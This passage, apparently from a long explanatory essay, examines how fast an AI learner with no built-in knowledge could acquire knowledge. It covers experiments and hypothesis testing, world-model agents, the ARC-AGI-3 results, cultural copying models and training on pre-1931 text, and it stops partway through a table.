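A learner can find the right hypothesis among a million in about twenty tests, and doubling the number of hypotheses adds only one more test, provided the right hypothesis is on the list and each test splits the remaining hypotheses roughly in half. To choose such a test, the learner has to work out what each hypothesis predicts for each action it considers. With a thousand possible actions and a million hypotheses, that takes a billion predictions before the first test. For a learner with no built-in knowledge, the natural list is Solomonoff's list of all programs, which no computer can work through. Practical systems usually keep a single neural network instead of a list and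 choose many of their actions partly at random, so they need far more experiments.

### Seeing and doing

A learner can't answer some questions just by watching, however long it watches. Imagine a red light and a green light that are each on half the time and match nine times out of ten. The red light might control the green one through a faulty wire, the green light might control the red one, or a hidden switch might control both. All three arrangements can produce the same record, so more watching would not reveal which one is real.

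Now the learner disconnects the red light from whatever normally controls it and keeps it on. If red controls green, the green light will be on 90% of the time. Otherwise it will still be on half the time. Suppose the learner checks ten times and finds the green light on nine times. That result is about 40 times as likely if red controls green as if red has no effect. If red has no effect, the learner can set the green light and watch the red one to distinguish between the remaining possibilities.

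The computer scientist Judea Pearl introduced a notation for this difference. P(green | red) is the chance that green is on when the learner sees that red is on, and it is 90% in all the arrangements. P(green | do(red)) is the chance that green is on when the learner has turned red on, and it is 90% only if red controls green.

Passive data can sometimes show which of two things causes the other. One light may always come on slightly before the other, or a power cut may happen to turn one off, as an experimenter would have done deliberately. Statisticians can also infer the direction in some cases by making assumptions about the noise. A learner that can only watch has to rely on one of these being available.

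A system trying to improve itself would have trouble telling from past training records alone which choices made models better. Suppose a laboratory's best models all used a certain training setting. The setting may have helped, or the engineers may have used it only in their largest runs. The system can find out by repeating a run with only that setting changed.

### How much a falling apple reveals

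A very intelligent learner might need few observations because it would make better use of each one. Yudkowsky argued for an extreme version of this in *That Alien Message* (2008), a short story set on an Earth where the average IQ is 140. Stars begin to brighten and dim in a pattern that carries one bit per second. The pattern stops after about seven weeks and 4,194,304 bits. Physicists work out that the bits form a grid, which they think is either a picture of objects in a five-dimensional space or the state of something like the Game of Life.

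A second grid begins ten years later, and its first 128 bits are enough to favor the explanation that involves objects. The third grid shows how the objects' motion changes, and the physicists have to make major revisions to their equations. By the fifth, they can predict almost exactly what will arrive. The senders are slow and not very bright. Humanity escapes into the senders' world half a billion years after they began trying to communicate, but for the senders only three days have passed.

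Yudkowsky argues that even Einstein made very poor use of his data. He claims that a superintelligence watching an apple fall through a webcam would be considering general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, by the third frame, though perhaps not as its leading hypothesis. He accepts that one bit can't be expected to rule out more than half of the remaining probability. But this limit is generous, since 20 well-chosen bits are enough to pick one hypothesis out of a million, and an uncompressed color image of 640 by 480 pixels contains more than seven million bits.

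The computational physicist who writes as titotal replied in 2023 that most of those bits would be useless. After twenty frames of an apple falling at a steadily increasing speed, the next frame adds almost no information. A better camera doesn't help if nothing informative is in view.

The frames would also fit many theories. Two apples dropped side by side attract each other too weakly for the movement to be visible, so their straight fall looks like evidence against Newton's claim that all masses attract. titotal calculates that the force between two small apples half a meter apart is only a few trillionths of a newton. A gentle breeze pushes on an apple billions of times as hard. To explain the fall by Newton's law, the learner would have to suppose that an unseen object about 10²⁵ times as massive as an apple is pulling on both. It would be simpler to suppose that the ground pulls everything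 equally, or that the camera is in an accelerating spaceship.

The learner also could not check how gravity changes with distance. Over a fall of one meter near the Earth's surface, gravity changes by about three parts in ten million, far too little for a webcam to detect. To measure the attraction between objects in a laboratory in the 1790s, Henry Cavendish needed lead balls of about 160 kilograms, a delicate balance and an enclosure to keep out drafts. Choosing general relativity over Newton's theory took still finer measurements, such as those of Mercury's orbit, which differed from Newton's prediction by about a hundredth of a degree per century.

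titotal illustrated the argument with pictures of an apple and some grass, then revealed that both were computer graphics. The programs that drew them contained neither theory of gravity.

The two writers are partly discussing different claims. titotal takes Yudkowsky to mean that the superintelligence would give these theories a high probability, while Yudkowsky says only that it would consider general relativity. That weaker claim is plausible, because Einstein began with the thought that a person in a closed box can't tell gravity from steady acceleration, the same situation as in titotal's spaceship example. The superintelligence could think of the theory by derivation, but the frames of the apple would give it almost no reason to prefer this theory to simpler ones. It would need better evidence before it could rely on the theory to design anything.

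The physicists in the story also have more than a few images to work with. They start with all the mathematics and physics of their own world, and they need the second grid to choose between their two best theories. Before they escape, they also learn from experiments the senders have already done, by reading some of the senders' physics papers and learning "far more from their experiments than they had".

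### Predicting orbits without finding the law

A learner can also predict its observations very accurately without finding the law behind them. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer with 109 million weights on ten million simulated solar systems. The network received the planets' positions at regular intervals and learned to predict the next ones. On new solar systems, its predictions accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation in position.

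The researchers then trained the network briefly to predict the force on each planet, using true forces as examples. They had a program search for the formula that best matched the network's answers. In Newton's law, the force is proportional to the product of the two masses divided by the square of the distance between them. The search found a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems, and none resembled Newton's. In three of the formulas, the force depended on only one of the masses and not on distance. The search found the correct law every time for a comparison model that received the true masses, positions and velocities.

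Vafa and colleagues found something similar in the board game Othello. They took networks that could predict legal moves and trained them to reconstruct the board. The reconstructed boards were often wrong, but they allowed exactly the same moves as the real ones. The networks had learned only as much about the board as they needed to predict legal moves.

The force test may be harder than it looks. Newton's law includes the planet's mass, but that mass has hardly any effect on the planet's orbit around a much heavier star, so the orbits contained little information about it. An experimenter who could push the planet could easily measure its mass. But the lack of information about mass doesn't explain why the formulas were so strange, or why they changed from one sample to the next.

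Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, asked what the network had lacked. They made three general changes:

- **Positions as numbers.** The original network received each coordinate as one of 7,000 separate symbols and had to learn which ones were neighbors. It never learned this well, and without a good map it couldn't calculate distances. The new network received ordinary numbers.
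- **Noise in training.** Small errors built up until the predicted planet fell into the sun or flew away. Adding noise to past positions during training taught the network to correct for such errors.
- **A short memory.** Over short time steps, Newton's laws predict a planet's next position from its current position and the one before it. The researchers therefore let the network use only the last two positions.

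With a memory of 100 positions, the network learned to fit an ellipse to the orbit and continue the curve, much as Kepler described orbits before Newton. The researchers could read the dimensions of the ellipse from the network's internal activity almost perfectly, but the force less well. When the network had a memory of two positions, they could read the force almost perfectly and the ellipse less well.

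The network that fitted ellipses made better predictions, because a long record reduces the effect of noise. Training a system only to predict orbits would therefore not have pushed it from Kepler's description to Newton's. Researchers who already knew the form of the law chose the short memory, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that they also had to know which quantities to look for inside the network. They did not test whether the network could apply what it had learned about force to a new problem.

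An experiment that pushed a planet could have favored Newton's description, but neither group's network could push anything. A planet that gets a push halfway around its orbit moves onto a new ellipse. A network that continues the old curve will immediately predict the wrong positions, while one that calculates forces can predict the new path from just two positions after the push.

### Agents that learn by acting

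Games and simulations let a system act as well as watch. One example is DeepMind's MuZero, which Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues described in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (2019). During play, it received the current position or screen image, the available moves and the score. From this it learned to predict what matters for choosing a move, such as the next reward and the likely winner, but not what the board would look like. MuZero matched AlphaZero's superhuman play in Go, chess and shogi, and set a record on a collection of 57 Atari games.

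Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2025), in *Mastering diverse control tasks through world models*, describe a more general agent called DreamerV3. It uses the same settings for more than 150 tasks, from Atari games to controlling simulated robots. It has three neural networks that start untrained and learn together:

- The **world model** compresses each image into a short code and predicts the next code and reward from the agent's action.
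- The **critic** estimates how much reward will follow from a given situation.
- The **actor** chooses actions.

DreamerV3 records its experience and trains its world model on it. The actor and critic then practice on sequences that the world model generates, each up to 16 steps long. A single real observation can therefore start a lot of practice without further contact with the game. DreamerV3's training also gives the actor a small incentive to keep its choices varied, so the agent explores without calculating information gain.

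The hardest test was Minecraft, a game in which players dig, gather materials and make tools in a randomly generated world of blocks. Getting a diamond means obtaining twelve items in sequence, including an iron pickaxe. Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2023) report in *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models*, an earlier version of the paper, that every DreamerV3 agent they trained found diamonds within 100 million steps. That is about 58 days of continuous play at the game's normal speed, while experienced human players need about 20 minutes. Training took nine days on one graphics processor, so the agent gained experience more than six times as fast as a person playing in real time.

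No person showed DreamerV3 how to play Minecraft, but its designers rewarded it for items along the way. They also made blocks easier to break, because an agent that acts partly at random rarely holds a key down for long enough. The learned networks were specific to each task, so 58 days of playing Minecraft did not help the agent learn to control a robot.

The experiments also showed that more computation can replace some experience. On two other tasks, larger networks needed fewer steps to reach a given score, as did agents that trained more often on the steps they had already recorded. *Improving Transformer World Models for Data-Efficient RL* (Dedieu, Ortiz and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent that set a record by earning about 70% of the possible reward in a two-dimensional survival game after only a million steps.

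*Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (2025) describes Dreamer 4, which learned the diamond task entirely from recorded play. Learning this way would be useful for robots, since a half-trained robot can be dangerous and somebody has to reset the scene after each attempt. But other players have to make the recordings first.

### What players already know about a new game

The person who takes twenty minutes has already learned the game and, before that, spent years learning about objects, tools and holes in the ground, so setting that time against DreamerV3's 58 days does not compare their learning speeds. In *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games*, Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues (2018) measured how much such knowledge helps by giving people versions of a simple video game that hid different kinds of familiar visual information. Removing some of these cues raised the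 time needed to finish from about two minutes to more than twenty.

The most important expectations were general, such as that objects matter and that things that look alike behave alike. Even the slower players already knew what a screen was, that keys control things and that a game has a goal, so the tenfold difference is probably a small part of what prior knowledge contributes.

ARC-AGI-3, which the nonprofit ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026, tests how well AI systems explore unfamiliar games. The system gets no instructions, so it has to experiment to find out what each control does and what counts as winning, then use what it has learned on harder levels. The score depends partly on how many actions the system takes compared with people, so a system that tries everything at random scores badly. In *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the foundation reports that people can solve all of the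 games.

AI systems' scores rose quickly. At the release, the best score was 0.50%, by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. In July, the foundation reported a score of 30.16% for Claude Opus 5. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, which the foundation published in September, reported 62.7% for GPT-6 Astra with the foundation's standard harness, the software that passes observations to a model and carries out its moves. Astra scored 99.9% with a harness that used OpenAI's own features for managing the model's memory. The lower score is the fair one to compare with other models' scores, but the gap suggests that much of the difficulty was in keeping track of earlier results.

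All three models had been pretrained on a vast amount of human writing, so they began each game with concepts such as keys, walls and winning, and with information about how people usually approach a puzzle. Their scores show that systems with broad knowledge can now learn a small new game in few actions. The scores don't measure how long a blank learner would take, but DreamerV3's 100 million steps suggest it could need a very long time.

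### The case for experience

Some researchers nevertheless think that systems should learn mainly from their own actions. David Silver, who led the work on AlphaGo Zero, and Richard Sutton argue in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025) that the supply of good human data is running out and that imitation can't take a system beyond what people already know. An agent that acts over long periods can generate its own data, which become more useful as the agent improves. Its rewards can come from measurements of the world, such as a patient's heart rate or a student's exam results, rather than from a person's opinion of its answers.

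One of their examples is AlphaProof, a DeepMind system that writes formal proofs. It started with about a hundred thousand proofs from human mathematicians, then generated a hundred million more by interacting with a proof checker. This is good evidence that experience can add a great deal to human knowledge, but not that experience can replace it, because AlphaProof needed the human proofs to get started.

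Silver then left DeepMind to pursue the stronger claim. His company, Ineffable Intelligence, was formed in London in November 2025, and he became a director in January 2026, according to Fortune (2026). In *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*, Sonya Huang and Alfred Lin of the investment firm Sequoia describe its goal, a "superlearner" that they expect to discover all knowledge from its own experience, from basic movement to major intellectual breakthroughs, with no pretraining and no imitation. It would learn in "a world built to teach it". To build such a world, the designers would need to know what the system should learn, so they would still supply prior knowledge, but in the environment rather than in the learner.

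Sutton has founded a company, Oak Lab, with his former student Khurram Javed. The Decoder's *Turing Award winner Rich Sutton founds Oak Lab to build AI agents* reports his view that current deep learning is "weak and inefficient" and needs new ideas. He also argues that generative AI can imitate but can't make real discoveries, because it can't evaluate its own output. This claim is too sweeping, since a language model can check its output with a proof checker or a set of software tests, as Bailey and colleagues' system did.

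The two companies may want different kinds of experience. In Sequoia's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, the Oak Lab founders call synthetic data "a big mistake" and argue that the world is vastly more complex than any simulator. They conclude that an agent must keep correcting its knowledge as long as it runs. They hope to build such an agent with a trillion weights. The Next Web's *The father of reinforcement learning is leaving Carmack* gives its target power consumption as about 20 watts, roughly that of a human brain.

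In Sutton's design, called OaK, an agent chooses features of its experience and sets itself the task of bringing each one about. It learns a routine for each task, learns to predict what the routine will do, and plans with these predictions. *The Oak Architecture*, a summary of his 2025 talk on the design, says that every part should learn continually. According to the blogger galtay's notes on the talk, Sutton said that some steps seemed finished, others needed better methods of continual learning, and for some he had many ideas but no specific proposal.

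The founders' earlier work includes AlphaGo Zero, which learned Go without human games. Silver worked on it and on the search for learning rules that Oh and colleagues described. Sutton co-wrote *Loss of Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (Dohare and colleagues, 2024), which found that ordinary networks gradually lose the ability to learn when trained on a long series of tasks. Resetting a few little-used units from time to time, a method called continual backpropagation, kept them learning.

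Public accounts of the two companies describe goals and designs but no results. Neither company has demonstrated a system that started without human data and learned broad knowledge of the world, so their plans don't yet show how long such learning would take.

### How long an experiment takes

A system can run a short program and see the result in less than a second, but other experiments take months. The table gives rough times for four kinds of experiment, and for 20 of each in a row, which is how many perfect tests it takes to choose among a million hypotheses.

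| Experiment | One round | 20 rounds in a row |
|---|---|---|
| Running a short program | 1 second | 20 seconds |
| Training the smallest GPT-2 with nanoGPT on eight graphics processors | 4 days | 80 days |
| Altering bacteria, growing them and testing the result | 1 week | 5 months |
| Making a batch of advanced chips | 3 months | 5 years |

These times vary widely. A tiny network can train in minutes, while the largest language models take months. The figure for chips leaves out design work and assumes a suitable factory already exists, though building one takes years. If 10% of the answers were wrong, the 38 or more rounds needed would take nearly ten years with chips.

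An AI that thinks faster could shorten the planning between rounds of experiments, but not the rounds. The gut bacterium *E. coli* divides about every 20 minutes in good conditions, so a single cell needs around eight hours to grow into a visible colony. Human cells in a dish usually take about a day to divide once. Making an advanced chip takes hundreds of processing steps, most of which have to happen in order.

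Running experiments at the same time helps more. If the learner can list all its hypotheses in advance, it can number them in binary and use each of the 20 tests to find one digit of the right hypothesis's number. All the tests can then run in a single round. Chip makers do something similar when they put many different test circuits on one wafer, the disk of silicon from which they cut chips. The method fails when the right hypothesis isn't on the list, or when one result raises a question nobody had thought to ask. A learner that knows little about chips would often run into both problems.

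Simulation can also replace some rounds of physical testing. Engineers simulate a circuit many times before sending it to a factory. But their simulators use measurements of real transistors, so a learner without those measurements has to make them first or get them from someone else.

Training runs take longer than software tests but less time than making chips. More processors can shorten a run, but only up to a point, and computing power also limits how many runs a laboratory can do at once. Changes to a system's tools need no new training, so they are much faster to test. The Darwin Gödel Machine completed all 80 of its rounds in less than a fifth of the time needed to make one batch of chips.

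## Learning from other people and machines

An engineer can read in an afternoon about chip experiments that took other people years. Learning from others is the only way to learn contingent facts without waiting for the world to produce the evidence again. But somebody must already know the facts, and the learner must have some way to take them in.

### Four ways to learn from others

| Method | What reaches the learner | What the learner needs first |
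|---|---|---|
| Predicting text | Whatever people wrote down | A learning rule, plus enough memory and computing power |
| Being taught | Explanations, examples and corrections that a teacher chose | A language or signal that it shares with the teacher |
| Imitating behavior | Another agent's actions | A way to match those actions to its own |
| Copying or distilling a model | Another system's weights or answers | The same architecture (for weights), or the same kinds of input and output (for answers) |

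Predicting text is the least demanding way for a system to learn from others. The system guesses the next word of a document, compares its guess with the actual word, and adjusts its weights to make that word more likely next time. Nobody has to explain anything to it. Language models get most of their knowledge from this stage, which AI companies call pretraining.

A teacher can save a learner a lot of work. Suppose a processor has a million possible speed settings and overheats above one of them. A learner that experiments alone needs about 20 well-chosen tests to find the limit. A teacher who knows the limit can show it two examples, the fastest safe setting and the next one up. But the learner must already know that if the processor overheats at one setting, it also overheats at every faster one. Otherwise the learner has learned about only two of the million settings.

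A program that learns by imitation can do badly at long tasks because the examples it copies may not show how to recover from mistakes. Suppose a program learns to drive from recordings of a careful driver who never drifts toward the ditch, so the recordings don't show how to get back on course. The program makes a mistake on average once every thousand steps. If it could correct each mistake at once, it would be off course for about one step of a thousand-step journey. If it never recovers from a mistake, it will be off course for an average of about 368 steps. Researchers can reduce the problem by letting the program drive and having a person give the right action for the situations it gets into.

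Machines can also copy knowledge in a way that no animal can. A ten-gigabit-per-second connection can copy all of GPT-3's weights, and with them everything it learned, to another computer in under five minutes. A system with a different architecture can't use those weights, but it can train on the original system's answers, a method called distillation.

Those answers can also contain information about things the learner has never seen. In *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (2015), Geoffrey Hinton, Oriol Vinyals and Jeff Dean trained a small network on the probabilities a larger network gave for handwritten digits. An ordinary label gives only the correct digit, but the larger network's probabilities also showed, for example, that a particular 7 looked slightly like a 1 and not at all like an 8. The researchers then removed every 3 from the small network's training examples. Once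 they had corrected its tendency to treat 3s as rare, it recognized 98.6% of the 3s in a test. It had learned what a 3 looks like from the small probabilities that the larger network gave to "3" for images of other digits.

A blank learner shares no language with a teacher and can't yet match anyone's actions to its own. Copying another system's weights would give it knowledge at once, but then it would no longer be blank. To learn from others by itself, it will probably have to start by predicting.

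### From word patterns to meaning

A learner with no built-in knowledge starts out unable to tell which groups of symbols on a page of English are words. Babies have the same problem with speech, which has few pauses between words. In 1996, Jenny Saffran, Richard Aslin and Elissa Newport played eight-month-old infants two minutes of unbroken synthetic speech, made up of four invented three-syllable words in random order. Within a word, each syllable always led to the same next one, but the last syllable of a word could lead to any of three others. The infants later reacted differently to the words than to groups of syllables that crossed a boundary between words, so they had noticed the difference in probabilities.

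Designers of language models usually do this step separately, by simple counting. A program finds the pair of neighboring symbols that occurs most often, joins it into a new symbol, and repeats. In English, "t" and "h" soon become "th", and then "the". Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, built a vocabulary of 32,000 such pieces, called tokens, from old books and records without giving the program a dictionary.

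A learner can then get at meaning by looking at the company that words keep. Suppose it is reading an unknown language and counts how often three words appear close to three others:

| | near "pell" | near "osk" | near "grint" |
|---|---|---|---|
| tavo | 8 | 6 | 0 |
| miren | 6 | 8 | 0 |
| sked | 0 | 1 | 9 |

It can treat each row as a list of numbers and measure how alike two rows are:

similarity(a, b) = (a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + a₃b₃) / (|a| × |b|),

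where |a| is the square root of the sum of the squares of a's entries. For tavo and miren this gives (48 + 48) / (10 × 10) = 0.96, where 1 would mean identical proportions. For tavo and sked it gives about 0.07. The learner still has no idea whether a tavo is an animal or a tool. But if it reads that a tavo did something new, it can raise the probability that a miren will do the same.

Neural networks learn lists of numbers like these on their own because the lists help with prediction. The lists can capture relationships as well as similarity. In 2013, Tomas Mikolov and colleagues at Google found that if they took the numbers for "Paris", subtracted those for "France" and added those for "Italy", the result was closest to the numbers for "Rome".

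Learning grammar reduces a language model's prediction error on nearly every sentence. Knowing France's capital helps with only a few sentences, but with enough text the fact is still worth storing. This is how pretraining supplies the contingent facts that Cowsik's self-play learner could not have.

### Whether words need experience

Many researchers have doubted that a system could learn what words mean from other words alone. In *The Symbol Grounding Problem* (1990), the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad imagined someone trying to learn Chinese from a dictionary written entirely in Chinese. Someone who already spoke another language might manage it, as a codebreaker would, but someone with no first language would go from one meaningless entry to the next forever. Harnad concluded that some words must be grounded, meaning that the learner must connect them directly with things it can perceive.

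In a mailing-list discussion, the AI researcher Ben Goertzel preferred to start his planned system, Novamente, with no knowledge, let it learn everything through its senses and movements, and feed it databases only later. His correspondent thought that such a system might flounder endlessly with nothing to help it interpret its first data. The correspondent also argued that stored knowledge need not get in the way, because the system could come to understand it gradually, like a child growing up in a house with a huge library. Goertzel still expected to try the stored knowledge first and to drop it if it didn't help because it was not grounded in experience.

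Stefik and Price (2023), in *Bootstrapping Developmental AIs*, argue that an AI should develop in the order children do. It would start with some innate skills, extend them by acting on the world, and only then learn from people and from reading. They compare language models to "pedantic children who have book knowledge but lack real experience", and say such models don't keep track of where their information came from or whether the source is trustworthy. But they admit that robots built to develop like children have typically not reached the abilities of a two-year-old. Systems that began with text have gone much further since then, which counts against the view that experience of the world has to come first.

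The usual reply to Harnad is that relations among words resemble relations among the things they describe, because people write about Lyon and Marseille, for example, in ways that reflect where those cities are. Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark tested this in *Language Models Represent Space and Time* (2023). They recorded the internal activity of Llama 2, a model trained only on text, as it processed place names. They used some of the places to fit a simple formula that converted this activity into latitude and longitude. The formula also gave fairly accurate positions for places that had not been used to fit it.

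The researchers had to supply true coordinates to fit the formula, so the result does not show that the model knew what a place is. But it suggests that a reader may need little grounding. Text can provide the shape of the map, and a few known points are then enough to connect it to the Earth. Similarly, someone who learned what fifty Chinese words refer to could work out much of Harnad's dictionary.

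The need for grounding also depends on the task. A program that runs some code and reads "out of memory" has connected those words with an event, and many of the events that matter to a system trying to improve its own software are of this kind. Text is less help with things that people rarely write down, such as how hard to grip a wet glass. Many recent models also learn from images. But a system can still predict its data very well without having learned what it would need to act on them, as Vafa and colleagues found with planets.

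### What people learn from one another

In his 1948 report *Intelligent Machinery*, Turing wrote that an isolated man "does not develop any intellectual power". He thought such a person must live among other people and learn their techniques for about twenty years, and may then make a few discoveries to pass on. He concluded that the human community as a whole carries out the search for new techniques, and Hall later reached a similar conclusion. Turing offered this as an observation and had no experiments to support it.

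*Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition* (Herrmann, Call and colleagues, 2007) compared how 105 German children aged two and a half, 106 chimpanzees and 32 orangutans did on the same physical and social tests. The physical tests dealt with space, quantities and causes. The social tests covered communication, learning from a demonstration, and understanding what another individual wants or sees. The table shows the percentage of correct responses.

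| Tests | Children | Chimpanzees | Orangutans |
|---|---|---|---|
| All physical tests | 68 | 68 | 59 |
| All social tests | 74 | 36 | 33 |
| Solving a problem after watching someone solve it | 86 | 10 | 7 |
| Using a stick to reach a reward | 23 | 74 | 38 |

Herrmann and colleagues take the results to mean that humans evolved special skills for learning from other people, and that these skills make the rest of human thought possible. If humans simply had more general intelligence than apes, the children should have done better than the apes on both kinds of test.

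The researchers also raise a rival explanation, that humans may have a general talent for reasoning about hidden causes, including other people's thoughts. This would fit with the children doing better than the chimpanzees at locating food from a rattling noise or a bump under a cloth. People designed and ran all the tests, which may have favored the children, although the researchers note that earlier studies found no significant effect of using human partners. The results also don't rule out that people develop stronger general reasoning after the age of two and a half, even without much help from others.

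The anthropologist Joseph Henrich argues in *The Secret of Our Success* (2015) that people dominate the Earth because each generation adds to what it learned from the last, and that a person without this inherited knowledge is not especially clever. Among his examples are explorers who starved in places where other people had lived for thousands of years. In the Australian interior in 1861, Burke and Wills tried to live on nardoo, a fern that the local Yandruwandha people ate. They did not fully follow the Yandruwandha method of preparing it, which removes a substance that destroys vitamin B₁, and they died. Their companion John King lived with the Yandruwandha and survived.

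In an earlier paper, Henrich (2001) used records of how new practices spread. If each person tested a new crop independently, adoption would be fastest at the start, when the most people have yet to switch. Real adoption usually starts slowly, speeds up and then levels off, as it would if people mainly copied one another. Henrich concludes that human behavior changes mostly through selective copying and only secondarily through individual trial and error. But adoption could follow the same curve for other reasons, such as a falling price that gradually brings in more buyers.

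The psychologist Steven Pinker and others give individual intelligence more of the credit. They argue that humans evolved to work out causes and improvise solutions, and that language lets them share the results. Someone had to discover how to prepare nardoo before others could learn it. Critics have also questioned Henrich's claim that large populations hold on to complex skills better than small ones. His main example was Tasmania, where people stopped making bone tools after rising seas cut the island off from Australia. In 2016, Krist Vaesen and colleagues argued that the wider archaeological evidence does not support his claim.

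The two sides agree that a person starting alone would get nowhere near modern science. But the limits Hall pointed out on one person's memory and lifespan may not apply to machines, because a single AI could keep running and add memory. In principle it could do the work of many generations by itself, but it would still have to carry out the experiments those generations would have done.

### Copying or finding out

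Rogers (1988), in *Does Biology Constrain Culture?*, showed that a population of copiers need not do better than one whose members all find things out for themselves, even though copying is easier than experimenting. He imagined an animal called a snerdwump, whose environment is always in one of two states. Each state has one right behavior, which gives a fitness of *w* + *b*, while the wrong behavior gives *w* − *b*. In every generation, a disturbance occurs with probability *u*, after which both states are equally likely.

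An individual learner finds out the current state at a cost of *bc*, so its fitness is always *w* + *b*(1 − *c*). A copier pays nothing and does what a random member of the previous generation did. That animal may itself have been a copier, so the information might go back many generations to someone who actually looked. Each generation multiplies the chance that no disturbance has occurred since then by 1 − *u*. If a fraction *p* of the population copies, the average fitness of a copier is

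*w* + *b*(1 − *p*)(1 − *u*) / (1 − *p*(1 − *u*)).

In one of his examples, Rogers set *w* and *b* to 1, *c* to 0.9 and *u* to 0.8. The formula then gives these values:

| Share of copiers | Copier's fitness | Individual learner's fitness |
|---|---|---|
| Almost none | 1.20 | 1.10 |
| 25% | 1.16 | 1.10 |
| 56% | 1.10 | 1.10 |
| 75% | 1.06 | 1.10 |
| Almost all | 1.00 | 1.10 |

The first copiers do well because almost everyone they copy has just checked the environment. As copying spreads, the copied information gets older. When 56% of the population copies, the advantage is gone and the population is only as fit as it was before anyone copied. The same happens when the environment changes less often. With *c* at 0.5 and *u* at 0.1, about 89% of snerdwumps end up copying, but everyone's fitness is 1.5, the same as if none of them did.

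Rogers concluded that the benefits of human culture must come from something his model leaves out. *Model 18*, an online tutorial on simulating cultural evolution, adds a more successful strategy, in which a learner copies first, checks whether the behavior works, and finds out for itself only if it doesn't. With Rogers's original numbers, the state of the environment stays the same from one generation to the next 60% of the time, because half of the disturbances leave it unchanged. If everyone uses the new strategy and checking doesn't itself reduce fitness, 60% have a fitness of 2 and the other 40% have 1.1, for an average of 1.64.

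The strategy works only if checking an answer is easier than finding one. This is usually true in software, since running tests on a program is much easier than writing the program. *Innovation and cumulative culture through tweaks and leaps in online programming contests* describes competitions in which entrants could read one another's code. Every entry after the first contained at least one line from an earlier entry, and in only 3.8% of entries were at least half the lines new. Entrants mostly copied the current leader, whose score everyone could see. An AI would have more trouble checking a claim about how to make a chip, because it might need a factory.

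In 2010, Luke Rendell and colleagues reported a tournament that tested copying in a more complicated world, with a hundred possible behaviors whose payoffs differed and could change over time. In each round, an agent could try a new behavior to learn its payoff, observe what others were doing, or use a behavior it already knew. It earned a payoff only when it used a known behavior. The most successful strategies among the 104 submitted copied heavily, although most existing theory had predicted that a mixture of experiment and copying would win. The winner learned almost entirely by observation and gave less weight to older information.

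Copying worked well because agents usually used the best behavior they knew, to get the highest payoff they could. An observer therefore saw behaviors that others had already selected, while an agent that experimented got one at random. Heavy copying did well even when experimenting carried no greater penalty. But when the researchers ran each strategy in a population by itself, the strategies that had done best in the tournament tended to produce the populations with the lowest payoffs. This is close to Rogers's result, since a strategy can beat others by copying their discoveries and still leave everyone worse off once everyone uses it.

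A learner also needs some way to choose whom to copy. *Feature-based reward learning shapes human social learning strategies* (2025) notes that researchers have described at least 26 rules people use, such as copying the majority or copying those who succeed. It finds that one general mechanism for learning from rewards can explain several of the main ones. If so, an AI may not need such rules built in, provided it can see how well its choices turn out.

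An AI that starts with no knowledge in a world full of people is like the first copiers in Rogers's model. Nearly all the knowledge around it came from other people's experience and experiments, so it gains most from copying at the start. Copying helps less as the AI catches up, because others have discovered less of what it still needs to learn. A laboratory that trains its model on answers from a rival's model faces the same limit.

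### How fast a machine can read

Meta trained Llama 3, a language model released in 2024, on about 15 trillion tokens. A token is about three-quarters of an English word on average, so this is about 11.25 trillion words. A person who reads 250 words a minute for eight hours a day would read 43.8 million words a year and need about 257,000 years to finish. A large training run takes roughly three months, so the model processes text about a million times as fast as the person reads it.

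An AI can learn from text quickly because thousands of processors can work on different documents at the same time. It also doesn't have to wait for the events in a history book to happen again, and it can process a description of a bacterial colony in a fraction of a second, however long the colony took to grow.

Llama 3 learns less from each word than a person does. Someone who reads for an hour a day for twenty years covers about 110 million words, around a hundred-thousandth of what Llama 3 was trained on. The comparison isn't exact, because people also learn from conversation and from everything they see and do, and they start with an evolved brain. But it suggests that present methods rely on an enormous supply of text. An AI that starts with no built-in knowledge and has only one small library might learn much less from it than a person would.

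The three months also leave out the centuries that people needed to discover what they wrote.

### Rebuilding missing knowledge

Some of what a learner needs may be missing from its reading because people kept it secret, lost it or never discovered it. A system that reasons well might fill some of the gaps. Treutlein, Choi and colleagues tested this in *Connecting the Dots* (2024) by training a language model on nothing but the distances between known cities and a city identified only by a number. Afterward, the model could name the city as Paris and answer questions about it. No single document contained the answer, but the distances could be combined to find it. One distance places a city somewhere on a circle, a second leaves two possible points, and a third rules one of them out.

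The researchers also tested whether models could identify whether a coin was biased after training on the results of individual flips, and write down a function's definition after training on separate examples of it. This worked in a range of cases but was unreliable, especially when smaller models had to infer complicated structures. All the models had already been through ordinary pretraining. A model that had never read where London and Rome are could not have identified Paris from its distances to those cities.

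Other gaps are much harder to fill. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien and colleagues removed writing on one specialized technical subject from the training data of models with 6.9 billion weights. The models then did poorly on questions about that subject, although their other abilities hardly changed. Further training on hundreds of millions of tokens about the subject did not readily restore the missing knowledge. The models could still use the information when it appeared in a prompt, but at this size, at least, they could not reconstruct it from general science.

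The broadest tests use models that learn only from old text. In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) describe training a model with 13 billion weights on 260 billion tokens of English published before 1931. A person reading at the same pace as before would need about 4,450 years to read it all. They mention a question from Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who asked whether a model with knowledge only up to 1911 could have discovered general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915.

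They have not answered it yet, but they tested whether models that had never read about a digital computer could learn to program. They showed the models a few examples of Python code, gave them a new problem, and counted it as solved if any of 100 attempts was correct. The models did far worse than models trained on the web, though their results improved slightly with size. Every correct program was either a single simple line or a small change to one of the examples. In the best case, they gave talkie a function that encoded a message by moving each letter five places along the alphabet, and it wrote the decoder by changing a plus sign to a minus sign. This shows some ability to infer how to undo an operation, but a system would need far more than that to rewrite its own software.

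Luo and colleagues compared several such models with a modern one on ARC-Easy, a set of multiple-choice questions from school science tests. Guessing would get about 25% of them right.

| Model | Latest text | Weights | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
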